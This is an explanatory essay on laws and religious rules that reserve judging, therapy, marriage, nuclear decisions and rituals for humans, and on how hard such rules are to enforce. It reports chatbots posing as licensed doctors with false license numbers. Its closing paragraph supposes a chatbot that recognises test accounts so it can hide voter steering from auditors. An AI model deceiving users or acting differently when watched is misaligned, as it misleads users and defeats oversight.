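In the EU AI Act, the principle that people must make the final decision in court appears only in a non-binding recital. France passed a binding legal limit on its own courts in 1978, two years after Weizenbaum published his book. Other legislatures, courts and religious leaders have since reserved roles, legal statuses, rituals and decisions such as prison sentences for people.

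### French courts

France passed its data protection law on January 6, 1978, four years after a newspaper revealed a government plan to link its files on every citizen. Under the law's first article, computing must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty.

The French *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978) prohibited officials and companies from making any decision appraising a person's conduct that was "based solely" on an automated profile of their personality. The rule for courts omitted "solely", so a judge could not base such a decision on a profile even in part. *Amendement no CL104*, by the member of parliament Paula Forteza, kept this distinction when parliament revised the law in 2018.

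The French rule leaves out the word "solely", which would matter in a case like that of Eric Loomis. His COMPAS scores were only one of the Wisconsin judge's reasons, so a ban on decisions based *solely* on a profile wouldn't have helped him. Under the French rule, the judge could not have counted the scores at all. But a judge could still read them, take them seriously and leave them out of the written reasons.

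The French rule covers only programs that assess someone's personality. It does not prohibit software that estimates compensation for an injury such as a broken leg. The justice ministry spent about two years developing such a program, DataJust, before abandoning it in 2022.

France also protects judges from profiling. *Amendement no 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) proposed a ban on reusing the identity data of judges, prosecutors or court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict how they do their work. The ban became part of article 33 of the justice reform of March 23, 2019. It applies whether or not someone uses AI, and the maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

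France was preparing to publish court decisions online with the judges' names, and Terlier and colleagues didn't want anyone to rank judges by how harsh they were or how often they sided with women. The blogger pommedeterresautee, who testified during the debate, recalls in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that officials also feared campaigns against individual judges and "forum shopping", in which people choose a court for its judges.

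These fears are reasonable, but the ban makes it harder to find out how inconsistent judges are, which people need to know before deciding whether to keep human judges in their role. One of the best arguments for AI judges is that US asylum judges differ widely in the share of applicants they admit, which researchers could discover only by comparing individual judges. Someone who published such figures about named French judges could go to prison. A narrower ban on publishing rankings of named judges would have dealt with most of these fears without restricting researchers.

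### Article 22 of the GDPR

Most of Europe has a weaker rule for a much wider range of decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organization may still automate such a decision in three situations:

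- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person explicitly consents.

In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

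Because of these exceptions, Article 22 doesn't reserve any type of decision for people. A country could pass a law letting a program decide small civil claims, as long as the law included suitable safeguards. Criminal cases come under a separate EU directive, which has a similar exception.

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right to object, which is one of four disputes De Cooman reviews about the article. People who don't know that a program is judging them can't object, so a ban protects them better. The EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a ban in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring.

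In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organizations may fully automate a decision. The three conditions would remain, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. For example, a bank would no longer have to explain why a loan officer couldn't decide a loan application.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has loosened this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025, organizations may automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them contest the result before a human. The earlier ban remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

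### How many countries endorse a right to a human decision

*From digital rights to international human rights*, a 2023 essay by the international lawyer Yuval Shany, traces the right to a human decision from a 1978 French law through the GDPR to laws and treaties outside Europe. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject a decision made by a program alone if the decision significantly affects their rights. An African Union convention containing a version of the right took effect in 15 states in June 2023. Shany expects the right to a human decision to become a universal human right.

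*The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, finds that governments and political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed the right. The endorsers include the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. The paper distinguishes the rights to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of AI decisions in advance, and to exclude machines from certain decisions.

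Only the last of these is a full exclusion, and it is the rarest in law. If people may only contest a decision, AI decides every case and a human sees only the few that someone disputes. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention requires even less, since it allows automated decisions that take the person's views into account.

The endorsements also differ in legal force. The American one that Shany cites, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was not legally binding. The number of endorsements therefore shows that the idea is popular with governments, but not that most people could now insist on a human decision. The ICML paper adds that it will become harder to say whether a decision is human as people and AI make more decisions together.

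Lawyers have made stronger demands for courts. In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("the right to be judged by a human"), Mohammad Owais Farooqui argues that the fair-trial guarantees in the European Convention on Human Rights and in the main UN treaty on civil rights already imply a human judge. In 2021 the body representing Europe's bar associations called for a right to a human judge "at all stages of the proceedings". The UN's expert on judicial independence, Margaret Satterthwaite, has since told the General Assembly that the right to an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge".

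The European Convention on Human Rights was written in 1950, and its drafters took human judges for granted, so we can't tell from its text whether they would have insisted on a human judge. The European Court of Human Rights hasn't yet had to decide a case about an AI judge.

### China's Supreme People's Court

China has the strictest wording of any major court system. Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's opinions on AI in the judicial field, *最高人民法院关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), bars AI from replacing judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results may serve only as a reference, and whoever decides a case is responsible for it. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

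The opinions, dated December 8, 2022, apply to courts nationwide, but they are judicial policy, not a statute. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings. The Supreme People's Court could therefore drop the rule without asking the legislature.

Article 5 also lets every user decline the AI's help or stop using it at any time. This seems to conflict with the newspaper report from July of the same year that judges had to consult AI. The opinions may have been meant to end that practice, but they also direct courts to support software that warns when a judgment deviates from the usual pattern. A judge who ignores the AI's advice can therefore still attract a supervisor's attention.

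China is encouraging much the same comparison that France made a crime. French lawmakers wanted to protect judges from outside pressure, while the Chinese court wants uniform judgments. Chinese judges still make the decisions and are held responsible for them, but they have less freedom to decide differently from their colleagues.

### India's draft rules

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) are more detailed but were still a draft when the Hindi newspaper Jagran described them in late November 2026. The court's AI committee published them for comment on June 3, after AI-generated fake judgments had appeared in legal proceedings, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* (2026). They would take effect in the Supreme Court when the Chief Justice of India issued a notification. Each High Court's chief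 justice would decide when they applied in that court and the courts and tribunals below it.

Regulation 4 gives judges exclusive authority over "matters of law, fact and justice". Regulation 20 sets out "absolute and non-derogable" prohibitions on the use of AI. No court may reach a judgment, order or finding of fact through an algorithm alone. AI may not decide a case or a sentence without human review, and the judge must evaluate its output independently.

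The ban on risk scoring goes further, because it applies even when AI only advises. Courts could not use AI to assess whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, whether to grant bail, or whether a witness is credible. This would rule out COMPAS completely, however accurate it became. Judges would have no score to consider, so the problem that the Wisconsin court left open would not arise.

Some of the "absolute" prohibitions contain exceptions. For example, courts may not use AI to monitor lawyers and litigants continuously unless another law authorizes it. Officers must take care to verify an AI tool's output, but may skip this if they record their reasons in writing. Overworked staff could start recording the same reason every time.

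The draft also presumes that courts should adopt AI responsibly wherever it isn't prohibited, and anyone who refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons. Courts could use AI to transcribe hearings, translate judgments, look up precedents and summarize documents. Meliniotis would object to the summaries, but India's backlog is so large that a judge without help may never reach some cases.

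### Therapy in Illinois

Weizenbaum thought computers should not act as therapists, and Illinois now prohibits this for services sold as therapy. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act on August 1, 2025, and it took effect immediately. Under the act, nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed human professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

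Licensed therapists may use AI for record-keeping and for paperwork such as scheduling and billing. Clients must consent before AI records or transcribes a session. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

The Illinois law reserves the professional role of therapist for people, but not the kinds of conversations people have with therapists. It exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a prayer app can still comfort a grieving user. A general chatbot that never advertises therapy may also fall outside the law, even if thousands of people in Illinois talk to it about their depression.

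The Illinois law's stated purpose is to protect the public from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. This reason gets weaker as AI improves. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built for therapy, adults with depression improved more over four weeks than people on a waiting list. The researchers watched the conversations and could step in, so the trial doesn't show that an unsupervised product is safe. If later trials did show this, Illinois would have to say whether it cared about a provider's qualifications or about the provider being human.

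### Legal personhood and marriage

Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI before any AI system had a serious claim to it. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's list also includes plants, bodies of water and the weather, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rivers legal rights as about AI.

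House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying a human or another AI system, owning property or serving as a company director. On marriage, its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, was mainly concerned that AI could acquire a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone.

Measures that bar marriage to an AI have very little effect on relationships. Someone in Ohio could still talk to Replika every evening, call it her husband and hold a ceremony. She couldn't claim it as a spouse on her tax return or have it inherit as her widower. Legal marriage is a sensible place for the state to draw a line because it gives couples rights against third parties, such as employers and hospitals, who never agreed to treat a program as a spouse.

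A ban on AI personhood also keeps responsibility with people. If an AI system could own property and be sued, its developer might leave it with $100 and tell victims to sue the system instead. This reason applies however capable the system is. The Ohio bill's declaration that AI isn't sentient is a weaker reason for the ban, because legislators can't make a factual claim true by voting for it. If evidence emerged that some AI system had feelings, the legislature would already have decided the most important question about that system.

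### Nuclear weapons and other military force

U.S. President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024, according to the White House's written account. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no way to check whether either side complies.

The agreement concerned the decision itself. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. This matters because a president with ten minutes to respond depends on whoever reports that missiles are coming. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American attack was false. If an AI system passed such a warning straight to a leader,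 a person would still make the final decision, but the system would strongly influence it.

Fewer written rules cover conventional weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, if a commander has judged it appropriate to send them. In November 2026, Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks included this agreement. Even if they did agree, "involved" could mean anything from picking each target to turning the system on.

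### Catholic rules on confession and preaching

The Catholic Church's strictest limits on who can fill its roles are older than computers. Its current code of canon law, from 1983, says that only a priest can administer the sacrament of penance and reserves preaching the homily at Mass to a priest or deacon. The code did not need to be amended to bar the AI character Father Justin from absolving anyone.

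The Vatican's main document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, came out on January 28, 2025. This doctrinal note contains few rules, but it treats some uses of AI as wrong however good the technology becomes. It repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and it condemns passing off AI as a person to deceive someone in a relationship. It argues that human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and an openness to God, while AI only performs tasks. On this view, a machine does not come closer to being a person by performing tasks better.

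Pope Leo XIV told priests in Rome in February 2026 not to have AI prepare their homilies. One of his reasons was that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without use. Another was that a homily shares the preacher's faith, which AI lacks. The first reason could also apply to a priest who relies on a book of ready-made sermons. The second, the argument from testimony, restricts AI more than canon law does, since the code reserves the giving of a homily but not the drafting. But Leo was offering pastoral advice, and a priest who ignores it can still say a valid Mass.

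Pope Leo has also declined to let anyone create an AI version of him to answer believers' questions. His refusal protects the papal office more than a ritual, because even if the AI explained Catholic teaching well, people might mistake its answers for his.

### Haredi rabbis on Torah study

Haredi Jews, who follow Jewish law and tradition very strictly, have no central authority to make such rules for all of them. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) describes a January 2026 meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, where rabbis, including elders of four Hasidic dynasties, planned a communal fast to protest against AI and discussed ways to remove it from homes and schools. Their decisions didn't bind other Haredi communities. Some Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban and argued that AI has permissible uses.

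The rabbis' main religious argument is that *ameilut*, or toil, is part of what makes Torah study sacred. They hold that a student who lets AI interpret a passage hasn't fulfilled the commandment, even if the interpretation is brilliant. A better model would only make the toil easier to avoid. The argument is strong for people who accept the commandment, but it doesn't obviously cover a program that finds a half-remembered passage. Searching by hand is also toil, and students have long used printed indexes to reduce it.

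Some Haredi leaders have a different worry. In May 2026 the Satmar Rebbe, who heads one of the largest Hasidic dynasties, warned in a broadcast that young people could reach "impurity" in a moment, even on phones meant to be kosher. He asked his followers to avoid phones with AI apps already installed. Although he described the danger as hell, a reliable filter would address much of his concern, which makes the concern a provisional reason for a ban.

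Louis Keene, a reporter at the Jewish newspaper *The Forward*, told Byron that a rabbi's strict rule makes no difference if nobody follows it. Religious communities have an advantage over states in this respect, because members who want to belong will often accept a rule that the police could not enforce. But members can also use chatbots in private, and a ban may mainly lead them to hide it.

### Which rules would survive better AI

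The table groups the rules by what they reserve and shows whether the main reason for them would still hold if AI did the job better than people.

| Rule | What it reserves | Main reason | Still holds if AI is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Decision: judging conduct in court without a personality profile | Protecting human identity and liberty | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22 | Decision: significant decisions about a person, with exceptions | Protection from errors and unaccountable decisions | Partly |
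| China's court opinions, 2022 | Decision: all verdicts | Judges must bear responsibility | Yes |
| India's draft, 2026 | Decision: verdicts and sentences | Judicial authority, and the risk of opaque or false output | Partly |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Decision: using nuclear weapons | None given | Unclear |
| Illinois law, 2025 | Role: therapist | Protection from unqualified providers | Mostly no |
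| State personhood laws and Ohio's bill | Status: legal person, spouse | Keeping rights and responsibility with people | Mostly yes |
| Catholic canon law | Ritual: hearing confession, giving the homily | Doctrine about who can be a minister | Yes |
| Lakewood rabbis, 2026 | Ritual: Torah study | Toil is part of the commandment | Yes |

A rule's wording is a poor guide to whether it is principled. Neither the Illinois law nor the French law of 1978 made an exception for excellent software. The Illinois law's stated purpose would allow one, but the reason for the French law would not, because even an accurate profile reduces a person to a profile.

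China's rule is principled in form, since it explicitly applies however much the technology improves. But the responsibility it protects is partly to the judge's superiors, who can discipline a judge more easily than a program. Susienka wants a judge to bear the weight of a verdict out of respect for the defendant. A court could satisfy article 5 by having a judge to blame, without showing the defendant that respect.

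The nuclear statement is the hardest to classify because the US and Chinese governments gave no reason for it. Fear of a false alarm would be a provisional reason, since it could be overcome by showing that a machine was safe enough, but this would take extraordinary evidence that nobody could collect by running trials. *Antiqua et Nova* gives a principled reason for the same rule, but neither government has adopted that reason.

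The most clearly principled exclusions of AI are in religion, where a community can define a ritual so that a machine's skill is irrelevant. States have less freedom to do this because they must justify their rules to people who disagree about what a trial or a marriage is for. They have mostly settled for requiring a person somewhere in the process, and the effect of such a rule depends on what that person does.

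## Whether exclusions can be enforced

A rule that only a human judge may decide a case is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when a judge has let AI decide it. Judges can also formally comply by signing whatever the AI produces, and people can take their dispute to a place where the rule doesn't apply. Even violations that are easy to detect may go unpunished if the responsible authority has too few staff to look for them.

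### AI drafts that look like a judge's own

In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, admitted that their staff had used AI to draft court orders. An intern had used ChatGPT in one case, and a law clerk the AI search tool Perplexity in the other. The judges withdrew both orders after lawyers noticed errors, including quotations that didn't exist. If the drafts had been accurate, probably nobody outside the two offices would have found out that AI was used.

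A court authority could run every ruling through a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's judges issue 10,000 rulings a year, and that AI drafted 1,000 of them against the rules. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the AI drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the other rulings. It would then flag 900 AI drafts and miss 100. It would also flag 450 of the 9,000 rulings that judges wrote themselves, so a third of its 1,350 flags would be wrong.

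As more judges obey the rule, a larger share of the detector's accusations will be wrong. If AI drafted only 100 of the 10,000 rulings, the same detector would flag 90 of those and 495 of the 9,900 that judges wrote themselves, so about 85% of its accusations would be wrong.

Real detectors have improved. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors, which on average wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Errors like these would be a serious problem in countries where judges write in a second language. Two years later Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested newer detectors, and the best one made almost no mistakes on longer passages. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest rulings instead of 5%, only 9 of its 909 accusations would be wrong.

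But even a perfect detector would find only AI-written text, while the rule is about who decides the case. A judge can ask a chatbot on her phone which side should win, then write the ruling in her own words. The detector would find nothing, although she hasn't given the defendant what Tasioulas and Susienka think a judge owes. It would flag the ruling of a colleague who reached his own decision and had AI tidy the prose. Courts could also log what staff do on court computers, but the log wouldn't include her phone.

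### People who sign without deciding

Records of how long each decision took, where they exist, can show that a person approved a machine's decisions without considering them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches, too quickly to have read the patients' files. Cigna defended the system as a faster way to handle routine claims.

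Automation bias can affect people who do take their time. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they thought came from AI. The researchers had made some of them wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual, but the drop is very large for people doing the job they trained for.

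Walter (2023), a policy brief on the EU AI Act, cites a 2022 online experiment in which laypeople also couldn't identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. Walter concludes that lawmakers should rely on human monitors only in the kinds of cases where they have been shown to prevent harm.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, reached a similar conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and that the evidence mostly suggests people can't. Some of the policies forbid decisions based "solely" on an algorithm, but an official can comply by rubber-stamping its output. Others require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, but officials often use this freedom badly. In Kentucky, for example, the economist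 Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to overrule a recommendation of release without bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. A third group requires "meaningful" oversight, although no one has found a reliable way to produce it.

Green also thinks these policies do harm. A government can use the promise of human oversight to defend a faulty algorithm, and then blame the official who failed to catch its mistakes. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. Both would have to go through public review before the agency could go ahead.

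Part of the problem is workload. Green told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). When Statens It, the Danish state's IT agency, assessed Microsoft's Copilot assistant for civil servants, its *DPIA Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2026) listed "de facto automatic" decisions, caused by poor human oversight and automation bias, among the dangers.

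### When human review adds mistakes

A conscientious reviewer can also make decisions worse. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq writes that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, and traces this finding to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work. But Meehl mainly compared experts with formulas, which isn't quite the same as having experts check a formula's answers.

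Huq's own example supports the opposite conclusion. It is MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment system that Pasquale criticized. Huq says about 85% of the system's fraud accusations were false, somewhat lower than Pasquale's figure. Having officials work with the system roughly halved that rate, to about 44%, though Huq observes that this is not much better than flipping a coin. These figures leave out any real fraud that the officials missed. The agency had little financial reason to look for errors, because its revenue from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million.

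More recent research helps explain when review is useful. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when they were worse. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in a randomly chosen half of bail cases. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following the score alone would have made them less accurate.

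Human review is a good safeguard when an algorithm is poor, as MiDAS was, but less useful when the algorithm is excellent. Someone who reserves decisions for people out of respect for the defendant can accept the extra errors from human review, but needs the reviewer to actually make the decision.

Huq also objects that human review could favor wealthier people. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate canceled its exams because of the pandemic and estimated the grades of 175,000 students, partly from past data. If students could appeal to a person, Huq expects that wealthier families would appeal more often, including against correct low grades. Human examiners would wrongly raise some of these, while poorer students would be left with unfairly low grades. Huq would instead have an auditor or ombudsman check how many errors the system makes and who suffers from them. That would improve the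 grading, but the auditor would be enforcing a right to a well-calibrated machine, which Huq prefers, and not a right to a human decision.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Judges have found one way to deal with people who merely pass on a machine's answer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

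If that were right, Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, would have done little for her. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision. The lender had, but it couldn't explain the score because it didn't know the formula.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected this division of labor. The judgment, CJEU (2023), goes through three conditions for applying Article 22:

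1. There must be a decision. The court reads this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It did, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

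The score was therefore itself an automated decision, even though a bank employee might make the final one. Treating it as mere preparation would have created "a risk of circumventing Article 22", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), adds that such scoring is prohibited in principle where clients give it a determining role. The German court still had to check whether national law contained a valid exception.

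This is a much better test than asking whether a human signed, because it depends on what the human does with the machine's answer. By the same reasoning, an AI system's draft refusals of welfare could count as decisions if officials approved almost all of them. A legislature could write the same test into a law on sentencing, which the GDPR doesn't cover.

The test is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores. It may be following the score, or its staff may have read each file and noticed the same unpaid bills that lowered the score. Telling these apart takes evidence that a single applicant can't collect. A regulator would need cases in which the score and the rest of the file point to different decisions, or a trial like the one in Dane County that withholds the score from some decision-makers.

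### Private contracts and foreign servers

An exclusion usually binds only particular institutions, so people can avoid it by using others. China's rule that AI may not replace judges applies to its courts, and India's draft applies to courts and tribunals. Neither stops a company from using software to settle its customers' disputes. Susskind has estimated that about 60 million disputes a year are settled through eBay's online system, far more than most national court systems handle.

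The state keeps some control over private judging because the winner often needs a court to collect the money. If courts refused to enforce awards that no person had decided, as Meliniotis proposes for parties who agree in advance to accept an AI's answer, fewer businesses would pay for such awards. But refusing enforcement doesn't work against a platform that holds the buyer's payment, since the platform can carry out its own decision. A legislature that wanted human judgment in those disputes would have to regulate the platform directly.

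National borders are even easier to get around. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the coding site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. A lonely person looking for a companion probably has at least as strong a reason to get around a block as a programmer looking for help with code.

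The Italian order still put pressure on OpenAI, which added privacy information and an age check for Italian users before restoring the service. A country may therefore be able to change how a foreign product works even when it can't keep its residents from using it.

### European inspectors

National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement of the EU's bans on certain AI practices, and member states had to name these authorities by August 2, 2025. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. A country missing from the list may still have had inspectors working, but someone there who wanted to report an employer for using AI to read workers' emotions would have had trouble finding out whom to contact.

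The Commission's own powers are newer. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to investigate and enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models and the rules on prohibited practices, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission's AI Office has said that it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and may turn to formal powers if these fail. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people at the time. They don't inspect offices or schools for banned systems, so the figure is of little use for judging enforcement of the bans, but it gives an idea of the scale on which the Commission works.

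Denmark's parliament passed a law to implement the AI Act on May 8, 2025, before any other member state, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. The law was due to take effect that August, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) notes, a year before the Commission got its powers. The bill, published by Retsinformation, lets inspectors examine an AI system on site, bring independent experts and call on the police for help. They can also issue orders and publish their decisions, which matters to companies that fear bad publicity more than a fine.

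According to *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis*, from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, three Danish bodies supervise the bans on certain AI practices. The digital agency supervises the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, scraping facial images and reading emotions at work. The data protection authority supervises the bans on predicting crimes from profiles and on sorting people by their biometric data. The court administration supervises some of the courts' use of AI, but the courts themselves rule on AI used in their judicial work. Leaving those rulings to the courts protects judges from a government agency that might want to influence their reasoning, but it also means that other judges would have to stop any who came to rely on a banned system.

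In September 2026 the digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including inspections in the telemarketing industry (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing is a sensible industry to inspect because software that analyzes call-center workers' voices for signs of emotion is illegal and would be easy to install. Workers may never learn that such software exists, but an inspector can find it on the company's computers.

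Even in Denmark, authorities are still finding out where public bodies use AI. In August 2026 the Danish Ombudsman began asking selected municipalities which AI tools they use to answer citizens and support casework (*The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities' use of AI for case processing*, 2026). Without a public register of such tools, an authority has to ask which ones are in use before it can inspect them.

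### Therapy chatbots in Illinois and Pennsylvania

By November 2026, seven US states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026). Illinois's licensing department can investigate suspected violations and fine offenders (IDFPR, 2025).

*Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, a Particle.news summary, reports that the state's investigations start with complaints from the public. This suits cases where a chatbot gave someone terrible advice, but it is much less suited to the harm Weizenbaum objected to, because a patient who feels better after coming to see himself as a machine to be repaired has no reason to complain.

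The law has changed at least one company's behavior without a fine. The therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois while it waited to learn what the law required. But because the law may not cover general chatbots, some people may switch from a product designed for therapy to one that isn't. That could leave them better or worse off, depending on the two products, but nobody chose between the products on that basis.

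State officials have also used older laws. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (October 2026) described Character.AI characters that presented themselves as psychologists and therapists. The states investigated the company for possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Consumer protection law forbids deceiving customers whether or not AI is involved, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a conversation amounted to therapy.

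Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, partly because one of its characters had given a false state medical license number. A month later, a reporter for the newsroom Spotlight PA tested other popular companion and role-playing sites. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five of them, including Replika, claimed to be licensed doctors in Pennsylvania and gave false license numbers. In some cases the reporter first had to create the doctor by entering a description, so the companies could say that users were writing fiction.

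One lawsuit evidently hadn't stopped the practice elsewhere. But the practice was easy to test for, because anyone can ask a chatbot for its license number and look it up. If a conversation never mentions a license, no one could find out with a similar question whether it has replaced a therapist.

### Visible acts and hidden influence

Rules about who signs, marries or claims a license concern acts that other people can see, whereas influence on a vote, a feeling or a judge's opinion usually leaves no public trace.

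| Rule | What an inspector can check | How people can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human judge may issue a verdict | The signature | Sign the AI's draft unread |
| Only human beings may marry | The marriage register | Hold a ceremony with no legal effect |
| No chatbot may claim to be a licensed therapist | Its answer when asked | Offer the same conversation without the title |
| Judges must reach their own decisions | Time spent, changes to drafts, computer logs | Consult a chatbot on a private phone |
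| No chatbot may secretly steer voters | Test conversations, company records | Favor one side only slightly |
| No companion may exploit a user's loneliness | Training objectives, usage data | Describe the same design as friendliness |

The rules in the first two rows can be enforced most reliably, because nobody has to catch the people who break them. The state only has to withhold something that people need from it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules that impose duties from rules that give people legal powers, such as the power to make a will. If someone makes a will without the required witnesses, the will is void, but they aren't punished. In the same way, a woman who "marries" her chatbot gets no widow's pension, and a bailiff won't seize a debtor's car based on a printout that no judge has signed.

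Such a rule protects more when the visible act is itself what matters. Ohio's bill concerns a spouse's legal powers, and refusing to register marriages to AI systems would protect all of them. Requiring a judge's signature protects less, because the signature is only a proxy for the judge's decision. Judges under pressure to clear a backlog can sign many rulings while giving each very little thought, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

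A court can make the decision more visible by having the judge record a provisional view before the AI's recommendation appears. The record then shows when and how often the judge changes that view. There is some evidence that the order matters. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard, people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design forced them to think first, for instance by making them answer before they saw the advice. They also liked those designs least. A tired judge could enter a hasty guess and then accept the AI's answer, but a record of thousands of guesses reversed within seconds would be good evidence that the judge wasn't deciding.

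A chatbot's influence on voters is easier to detect by testing the chatbot than by studying how people vote. A shift of one percentage point is hard to notice in an election result and even harder to attribute to one company. But an outside tester could pose as thousands of voters from both sides, ask the same questions about taxes, and compare the answers. The tester would miss a system that recognized test accounts and gave them balanced answers, so the authority would also need access to the company's instructions to the chatbot and its training records.

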